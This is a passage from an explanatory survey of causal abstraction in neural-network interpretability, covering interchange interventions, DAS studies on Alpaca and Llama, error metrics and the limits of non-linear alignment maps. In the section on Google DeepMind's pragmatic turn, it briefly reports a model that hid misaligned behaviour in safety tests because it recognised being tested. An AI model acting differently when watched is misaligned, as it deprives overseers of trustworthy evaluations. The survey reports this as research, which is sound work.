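These scores are the best from three runs and across several network and subspace sizes. They come from the 640,000 training pairs, not the 19,200 pairs set aside for testing, and guessing would give about 0.50. In one test, for example, the base is (A, A, B, C), whose answer is False. If we copy "whether w = x" from (D, E, F, F), both pairs count as unequal, so the algorithm's answer becomes True. With coordinates for both equalities in the first layer, the network gave the answer the algorithm predicted essentially every time. A search over groups of neurons reached only 0.60.

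They also checked whether the subspace for w = x merely stored w and x separately. They trained a second rotation inside it to isolate the first object, and accuracy was again about 0.5, so the network does represent the relation itself.

The same check had a different result for BERT, an early language model that the researchers trained further to judge whether one sentence implies another. The two sentences differ in a single word, such as "taxi" and "car", and adding "not" to both reverses the direction of the implication. DAS reached an IIA of 1.00 for an algorithm with one variable for negation and another for whether the first word implies the second. But the subspace for the second variable split into parts that identify individual words, with an accuracy of up to 0.98. The researchers concluded that this subspace was a "data structure" holding two words. A perfect IIA for a relation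 therefore supports predictions about what happens when one swaps the relation, but does not show that the network stores it separately from the things it relates.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability at Scale*, moved from networks trained for a single task to Alpaca, a general-purpose language model with 7 billion parameters (learned weights). They asked it to say yes only if an item cost between two given amounts. Alpaca was right 85 percent of the time. They wrote four algorithms that always answer correctly:

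| Intermediate variable | Best IIA | IIA with a random rotation |
|---|---|---|
| whether the price is above the lower limit | 0.90 | about 0.50 |
| whether it is above the lower limit, and whether it is below the upper one | 0.86 | about 0.50 |
| the midpoint between the limits | 0.70 | about 0.60 |
| the pair of limits | 0.72 | about 0.60 |

For example, suppose the base input has a price of 3.50 dollars and limits of 1.30 and 8.55 dollars, so the answer is yes. If the price in the source input is below its lower limit, copying the value of "whether the price is above the lower limit" from the source into the base should change the answer to no, whatever the amounts in the source.

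This experiment used Boundless DAS, a version of DAS that also learns how many coordinates each variable occupies. At first each coordinate takes a mixture of its base and source values. Training gradually pushes the mixture towards one or the other, until every coordinate belongs either to the variable or to the remainder. Where the method found a variable, that variable occupied only 5 to 10 percent of the coordinates.

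The gap between 0.90 and 0.72 understates the evidence for the first two algorithms, because the other two start from a higher baseline. The best evidence is that the alignments transferred to new conditions:

- Wu and colleagues learned one alignment with the limits 5.49 and 8.49 and reused it with 2.51 and 5.51. The IIA was 0.95, compared with 0.94 on the original limits.
- Adding irrelevant text before the question gave 0.83.
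- Asking for "True" and "False" instead of "yes" and "no" also gave 0.83.

On questions that Alpaca got wrong, the IIA for the algorithm with both limits was still 0.71. Alpaca may therefore have used the same mechanism on these questions and narrowly missed the right answer.

According to Wu and colleagues, an IIA of 100 percent would identify a correct causal structure in the network, though perhaps not the only one. They add that a low score does not prove the structure is absent, since the variable may be in a form that the method cannot find. Alpaca also makes mistakes, so it could not be expected to match a flawless algorithm every time. An algorithm that also predicted Alpaca's errors could in principle score 100 percent.

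### Benchmarks and arithmetic in Llama

By 2025 there were enough competing methods to need a common test. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and Wiegreffe, 2025) is a benchmark with four tasks and five models. One track scores methods for finding the components and connections that matter most for a task. The other scores methods for locating variables, by intervening on the proposed coordinates and checking whether the model's behaviour changes as expected. DAS did best at locating variables, while features from sparse autoencoders did no better than plain neurons. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), which covers a later competition based on *MIB*, reports that methods with non-linear components did substantially better at locating variables.

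A study of the language model Llama-3.1-8B shows how swaps can be used to distinguish between two plausible algorithms. The model can answer questions such as "what month is six months after August?", and it represents the months in a circle. It might therefore move six steps around the circle from August, or it might compute 6 + 8 = 14 and convert 14 to February.

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, used DAS to follow the variables through the network, separately for questions about months, weekdays, hours and ordinary addition. In all four tasks, the two inputs were present at the last word of the prompt just before the main block of neurons in layer 18. DAS could isolate them there with an IIA above 95 percent in the three calendar and clock tasks. After that block, the IIA for the month in the question fell by about 80 percentage points, while the IIA for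 the answer reached 100 percent. This is the expected result if layer 18 combines the inputs, but it fits both algorithms.

To distinguish them, the researchers copied activations from one task to another. If the model converts a sum into a month, activations from "6+8=" should make a question about months produce February. These swaps gave the predicted result at least 40 percent of the time for weekdays, months and hours. For months, they did so about as often as the model answers correctly without intervention. In the other direction, activations from "six months after August" made addition prompts produce 14. These reverse swaps gave the predicted sum more than 60 percent of the time, counting answers that were exactly 100 too large, and never produced a month.

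The clearest evidence is that, after the swap, Llama produced different numbers for sums such as 9 and 21. Both correspond to September, so a model that moved around a circle of twelve would not need to distinguish them. Even when Llama had answered a question about months incorrectly, the swap produced the right sum in 63 percent of cases, which suggests that the error often came from converting the sum to a month.

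Feucht and colleagues also traced the addition to 28 neurons, about 0.2 percent of those in the layer's main block. But when they tried to set the sum directly through the periodic features these neurons use, they had to scale the features up tenfold to get the intended answers, so later layers may also use something else.

### What other interpretability methods test

In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger and colleagues describe most other methods for studying a network's internals as tests of an abstraction too. The methods differ in which interventions they perform and in how much the high-level model contains. The examples below show these differences using the adding network with the input (1, 2, 3), for which it normally outputs 6.

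| Method | Intervention | Output | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patching a whole layer | copy both neurons from (4, 5, 7) | 16 | Does the layer carry the input's whole effect? |
| Ablation | set m1 to 0 | 3 | Does the output depend on m1? |
| Causal scrubbing | copy m1 from (0, 3, 8), where a + b is also 3 | 6 | Can m1 change without affecting the output if a + b stays the same? |
| Interchange intervention | copy m1 from (4, 5, 7) | 12 | Does changing m1 have the same effect as changing S? |
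| Steering | add 5 to m1 | 11 | Can we control the output through m1? |

Activation patching is a broad term for replacing activations. It often means an interchange intervention, but some authors also use it for ablation, and Geiger and colleagues recommend keeping the terms separate. Patching a whole layer corresponds to a high-level model with three variables in a chain, from input to layer to output. If patching the layer changes the output as much as replacing the input would, the layer carries the whole effect of the input. In this example, both change the output by 10. Patching the whole layer does not show how the layer represents anything.

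The high-level model for an ablation has variables for the input, the output and whether the component has been removed, but none for the concept the component supposedly represents. An ablation can therefore show that a network uses a concept, but not how the network uses it.

Causal scrubbing starts from a full algorithm. The researcher replaces the values that travel along the network's connections with values from other inputs. For connections that matter according to the hypothesis, the replacements come from inputs on which the algorithm's variable has the same value. For the others, they come from random inputs. The researcher then measures how much of the original performance remains. The algorithm guides the choice of inputs, but the researcher does not intervene on the algorithm itself, so the method does not test whether changing S in the algorithm matches a particular change in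 the network. Geiger and colleagues therefore describe causal scrubbing with the same three variables as an ablation.

Sparse autoencoders instead supply coordinates for the activations. An autoencoder that rewrote the activations as features and recovered them perfectly would serve as an alignment map. In practice some information is always lost, so the map is only approximate. Someone still has to work out which features correspond to the algorithm's variable and then run the swaps. The same is true of the directions found by a linear probe. The *MIB* result that autoencoder features did no better than neurons applies to their use in this kind of test, not to other uses such as suggesting hypotheses.

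Steering changes activations to control what a network does. In the adding network, adding 5 to h1 alone also gives 11, so steering works just as well on a neuron that does not represent S. Steering can even use activations that have the same value on every input, although swapping them between inputs would have no effect. Geiger and colleagues conclude that an analysis that leaves out interchange interventions may show how to control a network's reasoning without showing how the network reasons.

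### Dormant directions

A swap inside a learned subspace can also change the output by a route that the network does not normally use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show how. Take two perpendicular directions in a layer's activations. The first is disconnected, which means that it has different values on the two inputs but nothing later in the network reads it. The second is dormant. Later layers do read it, but it has the same value on both inputs. Now swap along the direction halfway between them:

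v = (v_disconnected + v_dormant)/√2.

The inputs differ in the disconnected direction, and swapping along v carries that difference into the dormant direction, which changes the output. For instance, suppose the base has the values (−1, 0) in the disconnected and dormant directions, and the source has (1, 0). Swapping along v produces (0, 1), so the dormant direction now has the value 1, although it was 0 on both inputs. Swapping the entire state would have left it at 0.

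Makelov and colleagues found a case of this in a language model that had to complete sentences mentioning two people with the correct name. DAS found a single direction in one block of neurons that seemed to encode the names' positions, although earlier work had concluded that this block contributed very little to the task. They expect such directions to be common because the blocks have many more neurons than outputs, so a large space of activity has no effect on anything later in the model. They also describe a successful case, in which DAS found a direction for the same information in the residual stream, the vector that the layers of a language model read from and add to. Further experiments on the model's components confirmed that direction's role. They recommend such additional evidence and consider the residual stream less prone to the problem.

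Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that the definition of an illusion is too broad, because even intuitive and desirable explanations can fit it. They attribute the cases Makelov and colleagues observed to how that team trained and evaluated its subspaces, but credit the paper with moving the field forward.

The adding network supports both sides to some extent. With (1, 2, 3) as the base and (2, 3, 1) as the source, h1 is 6 on both inputs, so it is dormant. h2 changes from 0 to 4, but the output does not depend on it, so it is disconnected. The direction for m1 lies halfway between the h1 and h2 directions and therefore fits the definition of an illusion for this pair. Yet swapping m1 gives 8, as the algorithm predicts, and sets the neurons to (8, 2), the same values that the input (2, 3, 3) would produce.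 Swapping the whole state leaves the output unchanged only because a + b rises by 2 while c falls by 2.

However, deleting h2 would make the test fail without changing any of the network's ordinary outputs. The network satisfies the formal definition of an abstraction only because of a neuron that it does not need. Saying that it "computes a + b" could mean that its coordinates respond to interventions as the algorithm does, which IIA measures, or that it relies on a + b to produce its answers, which IIA does not measure.

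Learned subspaces often have a larger effect than the whole state that contains them. To explain why, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, prove that, to a first approximation, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest pushes the output in the opposite direction. In the pair above, m1 contributes +2 and m2 contributes −2.

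They trace much of the excess to the training loss, because cross-entropy continues to reward a stronger effect after the model has already switched to the desired answer. In one small language model that completes film reviews, replacing the entire final state changed the log odds between two answers by the same amount as replacing the input. Replacing a single direction learned with cross-entropy changed the log odds three times as much. When they trained DAS to match the effect of replacing the input instead, most of the excess disappeared across fourteen models. IIA can hide the problem because it usually records only which answer is more likely.

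Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend using the effect of swapping the whole state as a reference, because measuring it involves no training. In their tasks, the correct result of a swap is the source's own answer, so an effect far beyond the source's is a warning sign. An algorithm that keeps something from the base, such as c, may correctly predict that swapping a part will have more effect than swapping the whole. In that case, one should compare the size of the change with the algorithm's prediction.

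### Scale, and Google DeepMind's change of aim

The Alpaca and Llama studies are three years apart, but their models are almost the same size. Both test algorithms with only a few variables, on tasks with very short answers. Nobody has written an algorithm of this kind for everything a large language model does.

Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a post from December 2025, explains why the company's interpretability team stopped aiming for complete reverse-engineering. The team was disappointed with the progress that it and others had made, and gave several technical reasons:

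- Networks represent more concepts than they have neurons, sometimes spread across several layers.
- Models now sample long chains of text, hold conversations and use tools, so the algorithm to be explained is far more complicated.
- Sparse autoencoders reconstruct activations with a significant error that shows no sign of going away.
- Networks repair themselves. When someone changes one component, others may compensate, which makes the results of interventions hard to interpret.
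- Methods for building networks that are easier to understand show no sign of becoming cheap enough for the most capable models.

The second and fourth reasons affect tests with interchange interventions most directly. A long interaction makes the high-level model hard to write, and self-repair can hide the effect of a variable that the network uses.

The team now prefers to measure progress on specific safety-related tasks. It spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, mainly trying to reduce their reconstruction error, and found that this taught it little about what they were good for. In one example from Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behaviour in safety tests, partly because it could recognise that it was being tested. When researchers suppressed this awareness by steering, the model showed misaligned behaviour about 8 percent of the time. The steering direction came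 from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better. Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, used this example to argue that partial understanding can be useful.

The team argued that ambitious reverse-engineering is one bet among several and that researchers should judge it by practical results, but did not claim that it is useless or should stop. The team also accepts predicting the outcome of an intervention as a valid task, which would include the tests described here. In the comments on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, one reader objected that people who choose their work by its expected impact within ten years will miss discoveries that come from open-ended curiosity. Another replied that most progress comes from small, practical steps. Both approaches continue, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues,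 2026) includes them among six current directions for the field.

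## Measuring how far an abstraction is from exact

The algorithm that best described Alpaca's price comparisons had an interchange intervention accuracy of 0.90, so about one swap in ten gave an answer that the algorithm did not predict. Under an exact definition of abstraction, that algorithm would not qualify. Measuring how good an inexact abstraction is requires choosing a distance between outcomes and a way to combine the distances for different inputs and interventions.

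### Worst-case and average error

Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern (2019), in *Approximate Causal Abstraction*, start from the two routes of the consistency condition. For an intervention i and an exogenous setting u, the distance

d(τ(Run(L_i, u)), Run(H_ω(i), τ_U(u)))

measures how far apart the two routes end. The error of the abstraction is the largest such distance over all allowed i and u, for the most favourable choice of τ_U. It is 0 exactly when the high-level model is a τ-abstraction of the low-level one.

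A worst-case guarantee covers every situation on the list, but one rare exception can ruin it. For models with a probability distribution over u, Beckers and colleagues therefore offer weaker measures:

- the average distance over u, for the worst intervention
- the probability that the distance reaches some threshold, for people who can tolerate small errors but not large ones
- the average distance over u and over the ways of carrying out a high-level intervention, weighted by how likely each way is

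They illustrate the last measure with room temperature. A room could average 70°F with one corner superheated and the rest frozen, but nobody who sets a thermostat does that, so this case should count for very little.

The petition in which voter 1 counts double shows how much the choice matters. Suppose the high-level model still adds up the three group counts and predicts that the petition passes if the sum exceeds 49. This prediction is wrong only when voter 1 votes yes and the counts add up to exactly 49. Let the distance be 1 when the two models give different results and 0 otherwise, and let each of the 66 voters in the other groups decide their vote by tossing a fair coin.

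| Who votes yes under do(G1 = 20) | Votes in the other groups | Error |
|---|---|---|
| worst choice of 20 people | worst case | 100% |
| always includes voter 1 | coin tosses | 6.1% |
| 20 people at random | coin tosses | 3.7% |

The last figure applies only if a campaigner recruits supporters at random. An opponent who can arrange a close vote could make the model fail every time.

### A matrix with no exact two-state model

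The values 1 and 2 can be merged exactly in the earlier three-state matrix, but not if its second row is changed to (0.1, 0.6, 0.3).

| X | Y = 1 | Y = 2 | Y = 3 | Y = 1 or 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

The merged value of X would now have to give "1 or 2" two different probabilities, 0.8 and 0.7. The other two mergers also fail, so no exact two-state model exists.

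One measure of the error is total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to any event. If the first high-level row is (q, 1 − q), its error is the larger of |0.8 − q| and |0.7 − q|. This is smallest at q = 0.75, where the error is 0.05. The second row, (0.4, 0.6), is exact. As in the total cholesterol example, no choice of mechanism can remove the remaining error.

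Someone who cares about the average error might choose another row. If X = 1 is nine times as common as X = 2, then q = 0.8 gives an average error of 0.01 over these two values, compared with 0.05 for q = 0.75. But choosing q = 0.8 doubles the worst error to 0.10.

Now add a variable Z that depends on Y through the same matrix, and use the high-level matrix twice.

| X | Probability that Z is 1 or 2 | High-level prediction | Error |
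|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.6625 | 0.0275 |
| 2 | 0.62 | 0.6625 | 0.0425 |
| 3 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0 |

We could have bounded these errors without computing them. Write f for the low-level matrix and h for the high-level one. Then

d(τ∘f∘f, h∘h∘τ) ≤ d(τ∘f∘f, h∘τ∘f) + d(h∘τ∘f, h∘h∘τ) ≤ 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.10.

The first inequality is the triangle inequality. The second holds because running the same process before or after each of two others cannot increase the distance between their results. In *Compositional Abstraction Error and a Category of Causal Models*, Rischel and Weichwald (2021) identify these as the key properties a distance needs for errors to add up in this way.

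The actual worst error, 0.0425, is less than half the bound. Starting from X = 2, the high-level matrix shrinks the first step's error from 0.05 to 0.0175, because its two rows differ by only 0.35. The second step adds 0.025 instead of 0.05, because its errors for Y = 1 and Y = 2 have opposite signs and partly cancel. If we kept adding steps, the error would never exceed 0.05/(1 − 0.35), or about 0.077, whereas the bound would reach 1, the largest possible error, after 20 steps.

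### Errors of composed abstractions

Errors can also build up when researchers abstract in stages. Rischel and Weichwald define the error of a stage as the largest distance, over all high-level interventions, between two results. One comes from running the high-level model. The other comes from picking a low-level version of the intervention at random, running the low-level model and translating. They prove that, for a low-level model L, an intermediate model M and a high-level model H,

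error(L to H) ≤ error(L to M) + error(M to H).

Some common measures lack this property, including the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how badly one distribution predicts data from another. In Rischel and Weichwald's example, two air conditioners affect the temperature of a room. The first simplification removes the influence of one, and the second removes the influence of the other. With both air conditioners at their highest setting, the divergences for the two steps are 0.22 and 0.39, but the divergence between the original and final models is 1.52. The original model gives a temperature above the lowest level in 39 percent of cases, and the final one in about 1.2 percent (calculated from the paper's formulas; the paper prints 0.01 percent). In similar examples, the divergence for each step can be arbitrarily small while the divergence between the original and final models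 is arbitrarily large.

Rischel and Weichwald instead use the Jensen–Shannon distance, which increases with the amount of information a single outcome gives about which of two models produced it. In the same example, the stages have errors of 0.20 and 0.22, and the total error is 0.37.

Beckers and colleagues show that approximating a low-level model and then abstracting it can multiply the error by the largest factor by which τ stretches distances between outcomes. In the petition, a model that miscounts one vote out of 99 is almost right at the low level, but the miscount reverses the result when the true total is 49. Abstracting first and then approximating the high-level model does not multiply the error in this way.

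Rischel and Weichwald also object that such distances require modellers to decide how much each high-level variable matters when they have only just invented it. Their own measure avoids this decision, but it assigns the same error to a confident forecast whether it is off by one degree or thirty.

Average errors can be added to bound the overall error only under a further condition. Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026), in *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*, prove this bound for total variation when the distributions of interventions at the different levels are consistent under translation. For instance, if the tests start from low-level interventions, translating those interventions must produce the distribution used to test the next stage. Two average errors of 5 percent then guarantee an average error of at most 10 percent overall. If the distributions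 don't match, the second test may have covered interventions that the first stage rarely produces.

### What 90 percent says about the inputs

Interchange intervention accuracy is an average over pairs of inputs, so a score of 90 percent does not mean that the algorithm is right about 90 percent of inputs. With 1,000 inputs there are a million ordered pairs, and very different patterns of failure give the same score:

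- Every swap among 949 inputs succeeds, and every swap that involves one of the other 51 fails, except when an input is swapped with itself.
- The inputs form ten groups of 100, and a swap fails exactly when it involves two different members of the same group.

In the first case, the algorithm describes the network perfectly on 95 percent of the inputs. In the second case, any set of more than ten inputs contains a failure.

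Geiger and colleagues dealt with this in 2021 by looking for the largest set of inputs without failures. They built a graph with 1,000 sentence pairs as its points and connected two points if the swaps in both directions succeeded. They then searched for the largest group in which every point was connected to every other, and could claim an exact abstraction only on that group.

Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, consider this criterion too rigid, because one failed swap is enough to separate two inputs. They also doubt that the average success rate can replace it, because if 70 percent of swaps succeed, the algorithm might be mostly right or completely misleading.

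One solution is to assign different algorithms to different inputs. Researchers who took this approach trained the language model GPT-2 small to add three numbers from 1 to 10. Up to layer 4, swaps could isolate each number, but by layer 11 they could isolate only the total. Between those layers, algorithms that first add two of the numbers were each partly right. The network may therefore have reached different stages of the calculation on different inputs.

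A combined model assigns different groups of inputs to different algorithms. Any remaining inputs go to a trivial algorithm that computes the answer in a single step. The trivial algorithm always scores 100 percent but explains nothing, so Pîslar and colleagues report both faithfulness, which is the interchange intervention accuracy, and strength, which is the share of inputs assigned to a non-trivial algorithm. A greedy procedure gives each algorithm as many inputs as it can handle at a chosen level of faithfulness.

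They also trained GPT-2 small to evaluate logical expressions such as "not (not X and Y)", with 64 possible inputs. At 100 percent faithfulness, no single algorithm covered more than half of the inputs, while one combination covered 75 percent and another 88 percent. When they required only 80 percent faithfulness, every algorithm, single or combined, covered all the inputs, so coverage no longer distinguished between them.

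The score counts only swaps between inputs that share an algorithm. If two parts held 50 and 25 percent of the inputs, these swaps would cover about 31 percent of all pairs. The procedure also chooses the parts by looking at which swaps succeeded. Predicting what the network will do with new inputs would still require a rule for deciding in advance which algorithm applies.

### How certain a score is

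Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, treats a score as an estimate of an average over a stated distribution of inputs and a stated distribution of interventions. If researchers fix the number of tests n in advance and each test scores between 0 and 1, then with at least 95 percent probability the observed average is within

√(ln 40 / 2n)

of the true one. After 1,000 tests, a score of 90 percent therefore means somewhere between about 86 and 94 percent. Narrowing the margin to one percentage point would take more than 18,000 tests.

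But researchers often check results as they come in and stop once they are satisfied, and every check is another opportunity for a lucky streak to mislead them. Asiaee therefore uses confidence sequences, which are intervals that have at least a 95 percent probability of containing the true average at every sample size at once. One way to construct them is to imagine betting against a candidate value m. The bettor starts with a capital of 1, which after n tests becomes

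∏ (1 + λ_t (score_t − m)), with one factor for each test t.

The bettor chooses the stake λ_t before seeing the result of test t. If m is the true average, the bets are fair, and the probability that the capital ever reaches 20 is at most 5 percent. So the interval excludes every m for which the capital has reached 20.

Asiaee tried this on a network that recognises handwritten digits, comparing a 512-unit layer with compressed versions that keep only 256 units. For one of these, the betting method needed 64 tests to establish an accuracy of at least 90 percent, while a simpler confidence sequence needed 1,141. The method also lets researchers concentrate on interventions that seem likely to fail, as long as they weight the results so that the average still refers to the original distribution.

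The same experiment shows how far a score depends on the interventions. In each test, every unit had a probability p of being swapped.

| Which 256 units remain | Accuracy at p = 0.1 | Accuracy at p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| those that vary most | 0.990 | 0.689 |
| merged units | 0.984 | 0.559 |
| a random selection | 0.954 | 0.521 |

At p = 0.1, even randomly selected units look like a good abstraction. Asiaee recommends reporting results for both weak and strong interventions, and stresses that a certified score does not show that the abstraction captures the causal structure of interest.

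### How a high score misleads

One reason a poor explanation can get a high score, even when the score is measured accurately, is that the intervention pairs are too easy. In the adding network, h1 would score perfectly as the location of a + b if the two inputs in every pair had the same third number. The inputs in a pair should differ in the quantities that rival explanations treat differently.

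Imbalanced outputs have a similar effect. If the algorithm's answer changes in only 10 percent of the swaps, a swap that does nothing scores 90 percent. One can correct for this by computing

(score − baseline) / (1 − baseline),

where the baseline is the score of a swap that does nothing or uses random coordinates. For Alpaca, using the random rotations as the baseline, the correction lowers the score of the algorithm that checks the lower limit from 0.90 to about 0.80, and that of the algorithm that stores both limits from 0.72 to about 0.30. It also helps to report separately how often the network is right when the answer should change.

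An explanation can pass many tests and still be wrong on rare inputs. If it fails on a fraction p of cases, about 3/p random tests are needed for a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one failure, or 299 tests when p is 1 percent. Méloux and colleagues checked this scaling on transformers built to rank the numbers in a list. They tested a false explanation that failed only when the first number was the smallest, which becomes rarer as the list gets longer. The number of tests needed to expose it rose in proportion to the length of the list. More tests from the same dataset cannot reveal failures on inputs that the dataset never includes.

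A flexible enough alignment map can even produce high scores on an untrained network.

### Testing the measures on systems with known answers

Nobody knows the true algorithm of a large language model, so it is hard to check whether a measure scores explanations of the model correctly. Méloux and colleagues built a benchmark of ten simulated systems with accepted explanations, including a gas, a population of predators and prey, and a 1970s microprocessor. They paired the correct explanations with deliberately wrong ones and tested more than thirty measures on them. Measures that compared only outputs, or only the information in internal states, did not reliably distinguish the correct explanations from the wrong ones.

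They also constructed six wrong explanations that are hard to detect from ordinary outputs. In their tests, interchange intervention accuracy caught two of them. A hand calculation from the equations, with swaps only between actual inputs, also shows it catching two, but not the same two.

| What is wrong with the explanation | Caught in the benchmark | Caught by hand |
|---|---|---|
| It omits a resource that changes the number of prey | no | no |
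| It omits a backup path to the output | no | no |
| It gives the wrong intermediate value and corrects for it later | no | no |
| It says that m affects y, but m does not | yes | yes |
| It is wrong only for a value of m that no input produces | yes | no |
| It says that m does not affect y, but m does | no | yes |

The benchmark's version of the score therefore seems to differ from the usual definition, and its results for the last two rows may not apply to other studies.

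The third row is also debatable. The system computes m = 2x and then m + 3, while the explanation computes m = 3x and then (2/3)m + 3. The explanation is wrong if τ leaves m unchanged, as the benchmark assumes, but exact if τ multiplies m by 1.5. Interchange interventions don't determine the scale of an intermediate variable, so they don't rule out the explanation.

Méloux and colleagues propose a measure called causal abstraction error. To compute it, they set one or more variables to random values, run both models and average the distance between the models' values for all the variables that the explanation covers, not just the outputs. In some runs they also disturb the variables that the explanation leaves out. The measure detected all six errors, and about 30 interventions were enough for most systems. Without the disturbances, it missed the first two errors. This result supports testing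 omitted components instead of assuming that they don't matter, but the same team designed both the measure and the errors, and only two of the ten systems had omitted variables to disturb.

### Comparing two networks without naming their algorithms

If a small network works in the same way as a large one, researchers could study the small one instead. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, test for this without first finding an algorithm for either network. They call two interpretations equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. Their procedure is as follows:

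1. Create variants of each network by changing components that do not affect the task, so that each variant keeps the original's interpretation.
2. Take two variants of one network and one of the other. Check whether the two from the same network have more similar internal representations, judged by how well a linear map converts one into the other.
3. Repeat this n times in both directions, and let s be the number of times that the variants of the same network were more similar.

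The result, called congruity, is 1 − |s/n − 1|. Congruity is 1 if the comparison does no better than chance and 0 if the comparison always identifies the variants of the same network.

Sun and Toneva calibrated the measure on transformers that decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six algorithms for this task, four that sort the list and two that count, and generated 100 transformers for each. Congruity was high between transformers with the same algorithm. It averaged 0.43 between transformers with different sorting algorithms and 0.01 between those that sort and those that count.

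They then compared language models from the GPT-2 and Pythia families on a task where the models had to complete sentences with the correct one of two names. Earlier studies had found that the two families use different components for this task. Congruity averaged 0.13 between families, compared with 0.73 and 0.92 within them. Two Pythia models were unexpectedly similar to GPT-2 models, for reasons that remain unclear.

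Sun and Toneva also prove bounds that connect representations to interpretations. Let D be the distance between the two networks' representations. Under several assumptions about how representations relate to components and outputs,

(D − δ)/(r + 1) ≤ difference between interpretations ≤ D + δ + 2ω + κ₁ + κ₂.

Here δ covers differences between the networks' outputs and departures from a linear relation between representations and outputs. r limits how much changing the components can alter the representations, and ω is the error when representations are used to recover differences between implementations. κ₁ and κ₂ measure how much implementations of each interpretation can vary.

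If D is much larger than δ, the interpretations must differ. A small D shows that they are close only if κ₁ and κ₂ are small too, and a vague interpretation allows very different implementations. The procedure also requires knowing which components can be changed safely. For GPT-2 and Pythia, that information came from the earlier studies, which had located the components that matter for the task.

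## Ruling out empty matches and rival explanations

Two rival algorithms for the same network can both score 100 percent on interchange interventions. One extra neuron in the network that adds three numbers is enough to make this happen.

The network's hidden neurons are h1 = a + b + c and h2 = a + b − c, and its output copies h1. Interchange interventions support the algorithm that computes a + b and then adds c, but rule out the one that computes b + c and then adds a, because the two neurons do not determine b + c.

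Now add a third hidden neuron, h3 = b, which the output ignores. The network's outputs stay the same, but the hidden neurons now determine all three inputs:

b + c = h3 + (h1 − h2)/2 and a = (h1 + h2)/2 − h3.

These two quantities add up to h1, so we can use them as new coordinates and keep h3 as the third. On the base (1, 2, 3), the first two coordinates are b + c = 5 and a = 1. Copying b + c from the source (4, 5, 7) changes the 5 to 12, and the output becomes 12 + 1 = 13, as the rival algorithm predicts. The neurons go from (6, 0, 2) to (13, −7, 2). Another linear map supports the algorithm that starts with a + c.

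| Algorithm | Coordinate for the variable | Value on the source | Kept from the base | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b, then add c | (h1 + h2)/2 | 9 | c = 3 | 12 |
| b + c, then add a | h3 + (h1 − h2)/2 | 12 | a = 1 | 13 |
| a + c, then add b | h1 − h3 | 11 | b = 2 | 13 |

Elementary algebra shows that all three algorithms pass for every base and every source. The coordinate for a + b depends on h2, and the coordinate for b + c depends on h3. Neither h2 nor h3 affects the output, so this dependence is not a reason to dismiss b + c while keeping a + b.

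### Matching any network with any algorithm

These rivals needed only linear maps. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove a much more general result for alignment maps that can be any invertible function. Under five assumptions, every algorithm that solves a task is an interchange abstraction, after some change of coordinates, of every network that solves it. The assumptions are:

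- The possible inputs are countable, which means that one could number them. This is true of texts and digital images.
- Different inputs always give different activations, in every layer.
- For every layer and every possible output, some setting of the layer's neurons makes that output the clear winner.
- The network is large enough to give each of the algorithm's variables a neuron of its own, in the right order, with a spare neuron in every layer.
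- The network solves the task.

Sutter and colleagues also prove that a transformer with random weights almost surely gives different activations to different inputs, if one ignores rounding. The adding network has this property with three hidden neurons but not with two.

The idea of the proof is easiest to follow in that three-neuron network, with digits from 0 to 9 as inputs:

1. Give every input a code, such as 123 for (1, 2, 3).
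2. Choose φ so that each new coordinate holds the complete code. The hidden state for (1, 2, 3) becomes (123, 123, 123), and the one for (4, 5, 7) becomes (457, 457, 457). Any coordinate can now stand for any variable of any algorithm, because τ can look up the variable's value from the code.
3. Swap the first coordinate, which gives (457, 123, 123). No input produces this combination, so we are still free to choose which hidden state it corresponds to. The combination identifies both the source and the base, and therefore the output that the algorithm predicts.
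4. Assign it to an unused hidden state that produces this output. For the algorithm that starts with b + c, we need a state with h1 = 13. There are infinitely many, because h2 and h3 can have any value.

The full proof repeats this construction layer by layer and then extends φ to the remaining states. An unused state is always available, because the swaps produce only countably many combinations while uncountably many states lead to each output.

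The construction works for absurd algorithms too. Suppose an algorithm records whether a is odd, then returns a + b + c if the record agrees with a and 0 if it does not. Copying the record from (4, 5, 7) into (1, 2, 3) should produce 0, so we assign (457, 123, 123) to a state with h1 = 0. The network contains no such check, and all the information about it is in φ, which is in effect a table of the answers the algorithm would give.

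### Perfect scores on untrained networks

The theorem shows that a suitable map exists, but not that anyone could learn it from examples. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained non-linear maps using reversible networks, whose steps can all be undone.

The first experiment used the hierarchical equality task, in which a network has to judge whether w = x and y = z are both true or both false. With linear maps, the accuracy for algorithms that use these equalities fell sharply in the third layer, as it had in the original experiment with distributed alignment search. With non-linear maps, it was close to perfect in all three layers. The earlier evidence about where the network holds the equalities therefore depended on the maps being linear. Even on a network with random weights, the most complex map scored over 80 percent, compared with about 50 percent for guessing.

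An algorithm that stores the identity of the object w stayed at about 50 percent with every kind of map. Sutter and colleagues suspect that their maps were too small, since the activations seem to identify the object. Successful maps were strikingly hard to find only for this algorithm, but Geiger and colleagues, in their paper on computational explanation, cite these experiments as evidence that such maps are strikingly hard to find in general.

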